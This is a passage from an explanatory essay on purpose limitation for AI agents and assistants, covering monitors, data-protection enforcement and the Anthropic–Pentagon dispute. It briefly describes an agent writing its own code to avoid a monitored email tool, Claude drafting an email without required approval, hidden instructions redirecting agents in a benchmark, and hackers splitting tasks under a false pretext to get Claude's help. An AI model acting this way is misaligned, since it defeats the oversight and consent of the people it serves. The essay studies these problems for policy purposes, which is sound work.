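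Copty and colleagues tested this on 887 synthetic requests to 35 agents. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of a detector's flags that were right with the share of real cases it found. A model that received the organisation's policies and the agent's configuration as plain documents averaged 45% over the four classes, compared with 79% with the profile. For out-of-scope requests, most of which the model had treated as legitimate without a profile, the score rose from 8% to 76%. The documents already contained the same information, so the improvement came from setting out the purpose explicitly.

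They also used the profile to rewrite or block material before it reached the agent. In simulations, the agent then fully refused 85% of out-of-scope requests, up from 49%, but it also completed fewer legitimate requests (91%, down from 97%). A retailer might accept that drop for refunds, since a customer can ask again, but a hospital might not.

A second test used AgentDojo, an existing benchmark in which agents handle email, travel, banking and office messages while reading material that contains hidden instructions meant to redirect them. A monitor scored each of more than 10,000 completed runs on how likely the hidden instructions were to have succeeded. With the profile, it ranked a successful attack above another run about 95% of the time, compared with 91% for AlignmentCheck, a monitor that judges the agent against the user's request. But at a fixed cut-off, only 76% of the runs it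 flagged were real successes, compared with 96% for AlignmentCheck.

AgentDojo is the more independent of the two tests because software checked what the agents did. But it contains no out-of-scope requests, so all the evidence on requests like the manager's comes from conversations that language models wrote and checked. People reviewed 100 of the accepted examples and found 98 correctly labelled, which suggests the labels are mostly accurate but doesn't show whether real managers write requests like these.

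Using the profile also means relying on a language model's judgment instead of a fixed rule. C-Trace always gives the same answer for the same labels, and an auditor can rerun its rules on the stored log. A language model can detect an offer on shoes in a delivery message, which C-Trace's table cannot reveal. But it can also make errors that are hard to predict, and an attacker can try to make it give a wrong answer.

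### Tools with no single purpose

C-Trace's table works best when a tool does one thing. "Issue a refund" has an obvious purpose, but a web search could be used to find a courier's phone number or look into a job applicant's private life. A tool that runs code can do almost anything a computer can. If the retailer labels web search as support, the monitor will treat every search as support. If it labels web search with every possible purpose, the monitor will block every search if any of those purposes is undeclared. Either way, the table fixes the purpose before the agent has a plan, although under Tschantz and colleagues' definition the plan determines the purpose.

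The simplest remedy is to make the tools narrower. The retailer could replace its general notification tool with one that sends a fixed refund confirmation and another that sends a fixed delivery update, neither of which could include an offer on shoes. The labels would then be fairly reliable, but the agent would be less flexible. If the retailer kept narrowing its tools, the agent would end up close to an ordinary website form. This remedy is hardly practical for coding or research agents, which are valuable because they can combine open-ended tools.

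Kaptein and colleagues describe a further difficulty, in which an agent writes its own program for sending email and so avoids the email tool that the company monitors. C-Trace would detect only a permitted call to the code tool, not the email. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* states that its guarantees hold only if every action passes through the checkpoint and each tool's declared effects match its real ones. A company can come closer to meeting the first condition by running the agent's code without network access, so that any email still has to go through the monitored tool.

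The designers' other answers involve looking at more than one action. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* splits a compound request into steps with separate certificates. If a user asks the agent to find duplicate records and delete the one the user approves, the first certificate allows only searching, and the second, for deletion, comes after the user picks a record. Kaptein and colleagues propose a policy that takes into account the agent's identity, its past actions, its proposed action and the state of the organisation, and returns the probability of a violation. Past actions matter because reading a database and sending an email are each harmless alone, but the first followed by the second may be a leak.

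C-Trace already records the sequence of events that such a policy needs. Its consent and erasure rules check earlier events, but its purpose-limitation rule checks each event separately. A retailer could add a rule that once the agent has opened a customer's purchase history to handle a complaint, it may not send that customer a product recommendation in the same conversation. However, Kaptein and colleagues offer a framework without experiments, and someone would still have to think of each rule.

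An AI agent often writes out its reasoning before it acts, which gives an auditor evidence that the doctor's log lacked. AlignmentCheck reads this reasoning along with the actions. If an agent writes that it will mention shoes because the customer seems to be in a good mood, the auditor can see the purpose. This helps only as far as the written reasoning matches what drives the agent's choices.

### Data after a permitted call

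A check before each action also does little to control how the agent uses the data that the action returns. The retailer's agent may look up a customer's orders to find a missing parcel, which is clearly support. Once the orders are in the conversation, the agent can use them to guess the customer's shoe size, income or state of health. Guessing requires no further tool call, so the table has nothing to classify until the agent tries to act on its guess.

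For this reason, Tschantz, Datta and Wing extended their definition from actions to information in *Purpose Restrictions on Information Use* (2013). They used a planning model that explicitly represents what the planner knows. This makes it clearer what it means to use someone's orders for marketing, but it requires at least as much modelling as the example of the doctor's X-ray.

Engineers have a more practical method called information-flow control, in which data keep a label as they move through a system. In the simplest version, the labels are "private" and "public", and the software stops private data from reaching a public destination. An older scheme that Tschantz and colleagues discuss uses purposes as the labels. Each input and each part of the program has a purpose, and the program won't compile if data labelled for one purpose can reach code labelled for another. In the retailer's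 case, the customer's orders would be labelled "support" and could not flow into the marketing tool.

This would stop the agent from choosing shoes based on the customer's orders and sending the offer with the marketing tool. It would not stop the agent from putting the offer in a delivery message, because both the data and the tool would be labeled "support". Language models also make labels spread quickly. Once a model has read a customer's orders, any sentence it writes may reflect them, so a cautious system has to put the same label on everything the model writes afterward. An agent that handles support and sales in one conversation would soon be unable to do one of them.

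Michael and Roesner surveyed 21 proposed systems for letting users control what agents may do, several of which use information-flow labels. Eleven of the 21 had a formal basis for their policies, but none had a formal proof that the enforcement software worked correctly. They also examined five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. These agents mostly asked the user to approve each action or let another AI model decide. People tend to approve requests without reading them once there are enough of them. Even when set to require approval, Claude sometimes created an email draft without asking, and its explanation was that it had inferred permission from the user's prompt. The retailer would have to add its own purpose check to an agent like this.

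## Can a purpose be specific enough to exclude anything, and who decides it?

Software that checks an AI agent's purpose compares each action with wording that somebody chose, so it can exclude only what the wording excludes. A regulator who reads a company's privacy notice has the same problem. The retailer could describe its assistant's purpose broadly or narrowly, and that choice determines whether the ranking of job applicants and the offer on shoes fall outside it. Writing a poem is a useful third test case because it is harmless but isn't what the retailer bought the assistant for.

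### Three wordings for the retailer's assistant

| Stated purpose | Writing a poem | Ranking job applicants | Emailing an offer on shoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| "To provide AI services" | Inside | Inside | Inside |
| "To answer customers' questions" | Unclear | Outside if a manager asks | Outside, unless the customer asked about shoes |
| "To answer questions about orders, returns and delivery, using email address and order number" | Outside | Outside | Outside as a separate email, unclear as part of a reply |

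A stated purpose such as "to provide AI services" covers anything the software can do. European regulators would probably reject it as too vague, but until they did, neither a customer nor a run-time purpose check could identify a use that it forbids.

"To answer customers' questions" excludes more, mostly because of the word "customers". It rules out a manager with a pile of CVs, who is not a customer, but not a café owner who has ordered aprons from the retailer and pastes three CVs into the chat window to ask whom to hire. Whether it rules out the poem is unclear, because some people would not call a customer's request for four lines of verse for a gift card a question, though a helpful shop assistant might well write them.

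The longest wording limits the topic and the data. Ranking applicants breaks both limits, since a CV is not about an order and contains far more than an email address. The limit on data is also easier for software to apply, because a program can recognise that a CV is not an order number even if it can't tell what the manager wants to do with it.

The offer on shoes is harder to exclude. The longest wording clearly excludes a separate marketing email, but if the agent ends a reply about a late parcel with the offer, one reader would accept the message as a whole and another would object to the offer. The retailer could settle this by adding "without promoting products" to the wording.

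The longest wording also excludes things the retailer probably wants. The assistant could not greet customers by name, check which address a missing parcel went to, look at a photo of a torn dress, or say whether a coat is waterproof. On a strict reading, it could explain a refund but not issue one, because issuing a refund is an action rather than an answer. The retailer can add each of these to the wording and still exclude poems and CVs. It loses little by being specific, because it doesn't need most of what the underlying model can do.

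### What people use chat assistants for

A company that offers a general chat assistant has much more to lose. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that more than 1 billion people use ChatGPT and that the leading uses are practical guidance, writing and information-seeking. The fastest-growing use is making, finding and analysing images and other media, which accounts for 7.8% of messages.

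In *How People Use ChatGPT*, a 2025 study by OpenAI and outside economists, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues classified about 1.1 million conversations and found that three topics made up nearly 80% of them. *What ChatGPT Users Want*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives the shares as 28.3% for guidance, 28.1% for writing and 21.3% for seeking information.

If OpenAI declared those three topics as ChatGPT's purpose, the declaration would cover most of what people do with ChatGPT but exclude none of the three test uses. A poem and a marketing email are both writing, and advice on which applicant to interview is practical guidance. The declaration would exclude making pictures, which is not obviously riskier than choosing staff.

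A list of narrow tasks has the opposite problem, as it can exclude too much. Anthropic (2026), which develops the Claude models, counted more than 3,000 work tasks in conversations from November 2025, using a US government catalogue of job tasks. The Decoder reports that in February 2026 the ten most common tasks accounted for only 19% of use on Claude's website, down from 24% three months earlier. A purpose statement that listed only those ten would therefore exclude about four-fifths of that use. One that listed all 3,000 would exclude much less, but very few people would read it.

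These figures come from different companies that sort conversations differently, so they give only a rough measure of the trade-off. They still suggest that any short list of tasks for a general chat assistant would either leave out most of its use or let in nearly everything.

Naming the kind of output doesn't help much either. In its June report, Anthropic (2026) sorted conversations into more than 30 kinds of output, such as explanations (17% of conversations) and documents and reports (15%). Many kinds were used about equally for work and personal purposes. Of the conversations that produced a plan or strategy, 44% were for work and 49% were personal, and for translations the figures were 42% and 44%. Even creative writing, which was more than 80% personal, included speeches and video scripts for work. Checking only the finished plan or poem would often not reveal what it was for.

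Some uses are in areas where a mistake could do real harm. Health accounts for more than 5% of all ChatGPT messages, according to OpenAI data in eMarketer's *1 in 4 regular ChatGPT users submit prompts about healthcare weekly*. Anthropic (2026) reported that coursework made up 12% of conversations on Claude's website in February, down from 19% in November, partly because some students were on holiday. These headline figures do not show how often people use assistants to choose employees or decide who gets credit.

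Naming a sensitive topic is a poor way to exclude a sensitive use. According to Fierce Healthcare's *40M people use ChatGPT to get answers to healthcare questions, OpenAI says*, nearly 2 million messages a week are about health insurance, including comparing plans and handling claims. A purpose that excluded "insurance" would block these users as well as any insurer assessing applicants. Excluding "recruitment" would stop a job-seeker from improving a CV. To exclude only the worrying use, the wording has to name the decision and the person it affects, such as "deciding whether to interview someone".

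### Saying what a system is not for

A provider can therefore keep a broad purpose and attach a short list of exclusions. For instance, the retailer's vendor might sell an assistant "for any business task except ranking job applicants or deciding who gets credit". This would allow the poem but forbid the ranking, which is probably what most people want. The vendor would also lose few customers, and under the draft guidelines on the AI Act, providers benefit from stating their exclusions consistently.

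However, a list of exclusions permits any use its author didn't think of. The vendor's wording allows the offer on shoes, along with any new use customers discover next year. A positive statement of purpose instead excludes every use its author didn't mention, including harmless ones. The GDPR requires a positive statement when personal data are involved, so the retailer would still need one for its customers' data. For a general chat assistant, exclusions may be the only kind of limit that is both specific and commercially acceptable.

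### Provider, deployer or user

The best reason to let the provider decide is that it has trained and tested the model. Anthropic's usage policy, for example, forbids some "applications for which Claude has not been developed or is not ready". A retailer has no practical way to find out for itself which applications those are. But the provider writes one set of rules for many customers it knows little about. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic then had to work with its partners and the government on access that suited a public health agency.

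The deploying organisation knows much better what it wants the system to do and whom it will affect. Only the retailer could have written the wording about orders, returns and delivery. It also has to answer to its customers if something goes wrong. But it may not know what its own staff are doing. The manager who uses the support assistant to rank applicants has changed its use without asking anyone, and the people who wrote the purpose statement may never hear of it.

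The manager might also use a personal account, which the retailer's purpose statement for its own assistant doesn't cover. Gizmodo reports that 27% of ChatGPT interactions in the 2025 study were work-related, down from 47% a year earlier. OpenAI's 2026 figures, which cover only accounts that individuals generally manage themselves, also include a good deal of work. Some of these users are self-employed or have their employer's permission, so the data don't show how much of this use is unauthorised. But they suggest that employers can't assume all work goes through the tools they chose. Making the retailer's official assistant too narrow may even encourage staff to paste CVs into another tool.

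The user knows best what a request is for. Five CVs might belong to real applicants, or a careers teacher might have invented them for a class, and the user knows which. Letting the user decide the purpose also makes sense in private life, since nobody else needs to approve a holiday plan or a birthday poem. But it fails almost by definition as a limit on uses that affect other people, because no request can fall outside the purpose of the person making it. The people with the most at stake, such as job applicants, don't make the request and so have no say in its purpose.

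### Anthropic and the US Department of Defense

In 2026, Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, went to court after failing to agree on limits for the department's use of Claude. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than its commercial one and permitted foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce them technologically and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

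In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most restrictions but kept two. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" provision in every Pentagon contract for AI services. As a statement of purpose, "any lawful use" resembles "to provide AI services", because it excludes only what the law already forbids.

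That was part of Anthropic's objection. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), pointed out that the US government can lawfully buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. He argued that the law had not caught up with AI's ability to combine such records into a picture of anyone's life, on a very large scale. On weapons, he argued instead that current AI was too unreliable to select and attack targets with no human involved, though he accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical for defence.

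The Pentagon's supporters argued that a supplier should not hold this kind of control. The acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, wrote in April that military authority and operational control belong to the president and the department, "not a tech company" (quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*). In the America First Policy Institute's statement *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. Thayer objected to a supplier becoming essential to military operations and then reserving control over lawful uses, because this leaves commanders unsure what they can rely on.

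Anthropic missed Hegseth's deadline of 27 February. That day President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company. In early March the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws. Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts, which reached opposite results:

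- On 27 August the California court struck down one designation and the wider bans. It found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, though it also held that the Pentagon is free to choose its AI supplier.
- On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. According to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority considered the designation reasonable after Anthropic's refusal and rejected the claim of retaliation. It accepted Hegseth's concern that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down and cause military operations to fail.

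On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the Washington case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). It argued that the decision exposes US companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because in three major cases since 2018 it had reversed rulings that had favoured the government.

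Despite the lawsuits, the two sides agree on some points. Amodei accepts that the Pentagon makes military decisions and may buy from someone else, and he offered to help it switch. They dispute whether a company can sell a model for some lawful purposes and refuse others without the government penalising it. The rulings therefore don't establish a general rule about whether providers or customers should set an AI system's purpose.

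The appeals court's concern about models shutting down also applies better to refusals learned in training than to limits in a contract. A contract clause can't make a model stop in the middle of an operation, and the California court found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its clause. A model that has learned to refuse certain requests might stop, as the public health agency discovered with the commercial version. The Pentagon could reasonably want to know about such refusals in advance, even if it accepted both of Anthropic's exclusions.

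Anthropic has a stronger claim to decide the limits on weapons than on surveillance, because whether Claude can reliably identify a target is a technical question about a product Anthropic has tested. Anthropic also gave a technical reason for limiting surveillance, that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended, but it objected mainly on the grounds of democratic values. An AI company has no special expertise in those, and nobody elected it. The "mass" in "mass surveillance" also needs a definition. Compiling files on a million people presumably qualifies and investigating one suspect does not, but the two sides could easily disagree about a search for everyone who attended a particular protest.

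### A public authority as the judge of purposes

A public authority can set limits that bind every provider and customer, and it can protect people who are not party to any contract, such as job applicants or the residents of a city under surveillance. In a democracy, it also has a better claim than a company to settle disputes about values. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier rely on this when they propose a democratically chosen list of permitted purposes.

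Such a list is difficult to write. *Response to Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada Consultation Proposals* (Snyder Caron and Gupta, 2020) describes the possible purposes of AI as "potentially limitless". It recommends separate rules for each industry, because companies can comply with the wording of general principles while evading their intent. A labour regulator could probably write a usable rule about ranking applicants, but it is less clear which regulator would write one about poems, or why anyone would want it.

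Another weakness, which the Pentagon dispute exposes, is that the public authority may also be the customer. If the government decides what AI may be used for and also wants to use it for surveillance, it has a conflict of interest. Congress arguably had the best claim to decide on surveillance, and it could change the law that Amodei considered out of date. But Congress is slow, and until it acts, somebody has to decide whether to sign the contract.

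Dividing the decision may be more practical. The provider could exclude what its model can't do reliably, the deployer could state the job, and legislators could prohibit the few purposes they consider unacceptable for anyone. Users would choose freely within those limits. This would work reasonably well for the retailer, since nobody involved needs the support assistant to rank applicants. It would not settle the Pentagon's dispute, because technical exclusions would still give the provider the veto that Hegseth objected to.

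### How to test whether a purpose is specific

Researchers could test how specific a purpose statement is. They would collect several hundred real requests to assistants like the retailer's, remove the personal details, and show the requests to people who did not help write the statement, such as lawyers, support managers and ordinary customers. Each person would decide independently whether each request was inside the stated purpose. If they mostly agreed, an outside auditor could apply the wording too.

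Simple agreement would be a misleading measure, because most people who write to a shop really do want to know where their parcel is. If two assessors each put 95% of requests inside the purpose, they would agree on 90.5% of them by chance. Cohen's kappa, a common statistical measure, corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of requests on which the assessors agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If they agreed on 96% of requests, κ would be only about 0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement no better than chance. The researchers would need to include many borderline requests to learn much.

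They would also have to measure how much each wording excludes, because everyone could agree on how to apply "to provide AI services" by counting every request as within it. A useful purpose would exclude a fair number of requests with little disagreement, and few of those would be requests the retailer wanted to handle.

Copty and colleagues at Microsoft ran something fairly close to such a test, in which human reviewers accepted 98 of 100 labels on requests to AI agents. But the reviewers were checking existing labels on synthetic requests, which is easier than judging real ones from scratch. AI companies already classify very large numbers of real conversations for their usage reports, so they have the material for a better test.

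Another version could help answer the question of who decides. The vendor, the retailer and a regulator would each write a purpose for the same assistant, and the assessors would apply all three to the same requests. Half the assessors would see only the request, and the other half would also see who sent it and what the assistant did next. The retailer's wording would probably work well for requests about missing parcels and CVs. The hardest case might be the delivery message with a shoe offer at the bottom, because assessors would have to decide whether one message can have two purposes.

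## Can departures from a declared purpose be detected and punished?

Even an unambiguous purpose limits a company only if someone notices when the company departs from it and can act. European regulators have persuaded several AI companies to change how they use personal data, but rarely by relying on purpose limitation. In several cases, the regulators knew about a company's plans only because the company had told them.

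### The Italian fine against OpenAI

On 30 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing Italian users' data. It reconsidered the order in its *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023), after OpenAI offered a series of measures. Within weeks, OpenAI published a privacy notice, let people opt out of training and introduced age checks, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026).

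The investigation continued. On 20 December 2024 the Garante announced a fine of €15 million, which Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024) described as the first under the GDPR for generative AI. The decision itself, Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024), divides the sum as follows:

- €9 million for failing to show a legal basis for training before it began, informing people badly and having no age checks;
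- €5.68 million for not properly carrying out an information campaign that the Garante had ordered in 2023;
- €320,000 for not reporting a data breach to the Garante.

The Garante did not include purpose limitation among its grounds against OpenAI, although it criticised how the company had stated its purposes. OpenAI's privacy policy of March 2023 listed purposes such as "to conduct research" and applied all of them to all the data it collected. The Garante objected that the word "research" did not precisely convey the nature or limits of the use, and that users could not tell from a general reference to improving services that their chats would train the model. Purpose specification is supposed to prevent these faults, but the Garante treated them as breaches of transparency.

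One likely reason is that the other breaches were easier to prove. To show that OpenAI had not settled on a legal basis before training, the Garante could ask for the documents. OpenAI produced one assessment whose first draft dated from February 2023, three months after ChatGPT's release, and another with no date. To prove incompatible use, the Garante would have had to work out why countless people's data were online and then weigh the five factors of the compatibility test. The maximum fine is the same for both breaches (€20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher), so a regulator gains little by choosing the harder one.

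A judge suspended the fine in March 2025, on condition that OpenAI guaranteed the full amount, and on 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the whole decision on jurisdictional grounds. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company with its main or only EU establishment in one country normally answers to that country's regulator for cross-border processing. The Irish regulator had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary on 15 February 2024, while the Italian case was still open. The Garante argued that it could still punish breaches that had ended by then, but the court held that the Garante should have handed the case to Ireland. The court did not examine OpenAI's other objections, so the judgment does not clear OpenAI of the breaches.

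*Establish, Then Escape?*, a commentary on the European Law Blog, finds the court's reasoning on jurisdiction unpersuasive and warns of an enforcement gap for the period when ChatGPT was launched. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum, the Italian decision was Europe's only final decision about that period.

### Commitments instead of decisions in Ireland

Many large technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, so the Irish regulator takes the lead in supervising their data protection. On AI training, it has mostly obtained commitments from them and has rarely reached a formal decision.

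Meta told Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) in March 2024 that it planned to train a language model on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts. It paused the plan in June after the DPC raised concerns, according to the *DPC statement on Meta AI*. Meta resumed the plan on 27 May 2025 with more safeguards, and RTÉ reported that the DPC wanted an evaluation of them by October. The DPC also reviewed LinkedIn's plans in a similar way, as described in its *DPC statement on LinkedIn AI Training* (2025). But it has neither approved the training nor found it compliant at either company, according to McCann FitzGerald's *DPC Annual Report 2025*.

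On 23 May 2025, a Cologne court refused to stop Meta's AI training. The ruling did not settle the matter, because a German consumer organisation had asked for an urgent injunction and the judges gave only a preliminary view. They focused on whether Meta had a legitimate interest and whether it was unlawfully combining data from different services. In July 2024, Brazil's regulator had ordered Meta to suspend similar training, mainly over its legal basis, transparency and the risks to children. It lifted the order at the end of August, after Meta agreed to a compliance plan.

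The Irish regulator was tougher on X. In August 2024 it used its power to apply urgently to the High Court for an order suspending, restricting or prohibiting the use of personal data, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *DPC welcomes end of AI action against X*. X promised to stop training its chatbot, Grok, on European users' public posts, and made this permanent in September. It also agreed to delete the datasets, according to Simmons & Simmons' *DPC 2024 Annual Report*. Decision Marketing's *Musk bows to pressure to ditch ‘illegal’ AI training plan* reported noyb's complaint that the case did not address the main violations. A settlement leaves the legal question open, even if it gets the regulator nearly everything it asked for.

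In April 2025 the Data Protection Commission opened a formal inquiry into whether training Grok on those posts was lawful. McCann FitzGerald lists purpose limitation among the inquiry's subjects, along with lawfulness and transparency. The Commission could therefore rule directly on whether developers may train a general-purpose model on posts written for other users.

The latest case concerns AI agents. In November 2026, X confirmed that it had suspended training on information that its agent, Grok Bot, had gathered about other people (EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* (2026)). On 4 December, Ireland's Data Protection Commission announced that several companies had planned to train models on private messages that their agents or similar tools could access, and had now committed not to. The Commission said that such training does not comply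 with the GDPR (*DPC statement on AI agents* (2026)).

This looks like a clear change of purpose. People connect an agent to their email to get help answering it, and those who wrote to them may not know the agent exists. Yet the statement describes the training as a serious intrusion into people's private space and doesn't mention purpose limitation. The companies may not care much which principle the regulator had in mind, but a retailer wondering whether it can train a model on support chats would learn more from a worked compatibility test than from a statement about intrusion.

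### A South Korean case about purpose

In April 2021, South Korea's data protection authority fined the start-up Scatter Lab 103.3 million won (about $93,000) for several breaches, including using personal messages beyond the purpose for which it had collected them. People had given the company their private KakaoTalk messages through apps that offered to analyse their relationships, and the company used the messages to train a chatbot called Lee Luda. Its privacy policy mentioned developing new services, but the authority found that this was not enough to make people expect such a chatbot.

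That finding is close to the Article 29 Working Party's view that vague wording can't cover an unexpected use. But the case was unusually simple, because the original apps had a narrow purpose, the chatbot was a separate product from the same company, and users had noticed that it sometimes repeated what looked like real names and addresses. A regulator would have none of these advantages with a developer that scrapes the web for a general-purpose model, unless the model also repeated people's data.

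### Why departures are hard to see

Inspectors visited Sligo County Council's camera sites and control rooms in June 2025 to check whether the council had obeyed an order about its surveillance cameras, and they noted the new signs, according to the Irish Data Protection Commission's *DPC Annual Report 2025* (2026). An inspector checking an AI system has much less to look at.

Suppose the retailer's manager has spent six months using the support assistant to rank job applicants. Rejected applicants have a right to ask the retailer how it used their data, but they would first have to suspect something, and they see only the rejection. Customers whose chats trained a model have just as little reason for suspicion, since nothing about their accounts has changed. Researchers use membership inference to try to tell from the outside whether a model's training data included a given text. When Michael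 Duan and colleagues tested several such methods on language models in 2024, most did barely better than guessing.

The AI company that hosts the model may be able to see the requests, but the CVs arrive through the same account as thousands of questions about parcels, and the same model processes both. The AI company also serves many other businesses, some of which may openly use the model for recruitment. It may not know what purpose the retailer has declared to its customers, so it could read every request without knowing which ones depart from that purpose.

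Only the retailer has both the requests and the declared purpose, and it judges its own compliance. If it decides that a new use is compatible, it keeps the assessment in its own files. A regulator can demand the assessment but needs some reason to pick this retailer from the thousands with a chatbot. The AI Act's duty to keep automatic logs won't help much, because it applies to high-risk systems. An assistant that its vendor sold only for order questions is not high-risk, so the retailer may have no record of the manager's requests by the time anybody asks.

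If a retailer runs an open-weight model on its own computers, the model's developer doesn't see the requests, so it can't check whether the retailer is keeping to the licence.

Even an inspector with complete logs would have to decide what each action was for. Tschantz and colleagues used the example of the doctor's X-ray to show that actions taken for different purposes can leave the same record. The inspector could easily classify the case of the CVs but might have trouble with the offer on shoes.

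Regulators have learned of departures from declared purposes in several ways. Scatter Lab's chatbot revealed its training data. In 2019, NBC News reported that the photo app Ever was using customers' pictures to develop face recognition. Meta and LinkedIn informed the Irish regulator themselves. These cases do not show how many companies have changed their purposes without anyone noticing.

### What AI companies see, and what it costs to look

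Companies that host models can enforce their usage policies without waiting for a regulator, and they do catch some serious abuse. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks that broke its policies since it began publishing such reports in February 2024. In November 2025 Anthropic described a campaign in which hackers used Claude to target about 30 organisations, and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers had split the work into innocent-looking tasks, and Claude had accepted their false claim that they worked for a security company testing its clients' defences. Anthropic noticed the pattern of activity, investigated for ten days and banned the accounts.

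Analyzing many conversations together can reveal misuse that isn't apparent in any single one. Clio, a tool Anthropic built and described in 2024, groups conversations by topic and shows analysts summaries instead of the conversations themselves. It helped Anthropic find a network of accounts that was producing search engine spam through requests that looked harmless individually.

However, these reports mostly concern hackers, fraudsters and propagandists, and show little about ordinary businesses that use an assistant for something its vendor ruled out. A list of banned accounts also can't show what share of violations a company finds, because nobody knows how many it misses. Outside researchers can't easily supply the missing information. The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and elsewhere, gave the major developers an average of about 40 points out of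 100 for openness, down from 58 a year earlier. It found them especially secretive about how people use their models after release. Sometimes even the supplier can't directly see what a customer does, as with the Pentagon's use of Claude.

Closer monitoring reduces users' privacy. To find out whether somebody is using an order assistant for recruitment, a company has to examine messages that may contain CVs, along with many more from customers who only want a refund. Examining these messages counts as processing personal data, so it needs its own purpose and legal basis. A log kept to detect misuse can also end up being used for other purposes. In 2025, a US court hearing the New York Times's copyright claim ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including ones that users had asked it to delete.

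A company might prefer not to tell people how it watches for misuse, in case they learn to avoid detection. The Irish regulator has heard this argument about fraud-detection systems and replied that companies must still inform people before processing starts (Woollacott, 2026, *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements*).

The retailer can check requests itself, on the systems that already hold the messages, and keep only a label such as "order" or "recruitment" with a date. This is roughly what a run-time purpose check does. An auditor could then count the labels without a second company reading every chat. But the retailer would be producing the evidence against itself, so the auditor would need to read a sample of full conversations to find out whether the retailer had labelled them honestly.

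### Fines and orders to stop

A fine can be costly, but it comes late and may be overturned on appeal. The Garante's €15 million fine was about 1.6% of OpenAI's worldwide turnover in 2023, and OpenAI no longer has to pay it. In the same month, a Luxembourg court annulled a €746 million fine against Amazon over targeted advertising, the Cross-Border Data Forum reported. The court largely agreed that Amazon had broken the rules but found that the regulator had not properly assessed fault and proportionality.

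Orders to stop can work much faster than fines. Italy's temporary ban led OpenAI to change ChatGPT within weeks, whereas the fine took until the end of the following year. X gave up training on European posts within days of the Irish regulator's application to court. In both cases the regulator acted early, when the company could still comply fairly easily.

An order to stop a practice is harder to enforce once a business depends on that practice. In April 2025 Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined TikTok €530 million over transfers of user data to China and ordered it to bring them into compliance within six months or suspend them. TikTok told the High Court that obeying would mean relocating thousands of staff and spending billions of dollars, and that it could not reverse these steps if it later won its appeal. The Commission reports that in November the court put the orders on hold,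 on conditions that included telling users more about the transfers. By June 2026 the Commission was reconsidering the ban after a court ruling (The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission reconsidering TikTok data-transfer ban after court ruling* (2026)). The company behind a widely used AI model, and its customers, could also argue that obeying an order would cause them irreversible harm.

### Deleting a model

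If a company trained a model on data it should not have used, a ban on further training lets it keep the benefit. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has therefore sometimes ordered companies to delete the model as well as the data.

The FTC's first AI case to require a company to delete its models was against Everalbum, which ran the Ever app. The FTC alleged that the company had misled users about when it applied face recognition to their photos and had kept photos from accounts they had deactivated. Under a settlement announced in January 2021, Everalbum had to delete the models and algorithms it had developed with users' photos, but it paid no fine. In March 2022, WW, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to pay $1.5 million and to destroy any algorithms derived from data that its weight-loss app had collected from children without their parents' permission.

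Everalbum was about deception and WW about children's privacy. Neither case applied purpose limitation as such, since US federal law has no general purpose limitation rule for companies. But the Everalbum order addresses Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's concern because it covers the model trained on the data, whether or not that model still contains personal data.

European regulators have a similar power, at least on paper. The GDPR allows them to order the erasure of personal data and ban processing. Under the EDPB's 2024 opinion, they may also order a developer to erase an unlawfully trained model if milder measures are not enough. Any such order must be proportionate, and that assessment is different for a general-purpose model than for a photo app.

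Suppose a vendor trained a general-purpose model on a retailer's support chats without permission. The chats are a tiny part of the training data, and no single set of parameters stores what the model learned from them. To remove their influence completely, the vendor would have to retrain the model without them, at great expense. If the model were withdrawn in the meantime, a hospital and a bank unconnected to the chats might lose a service they rely on. Other companies may have fine-tuned their own versions, which an order against the vendor would not automatically cover. If the model were open-weight, nobody could recall the copies.

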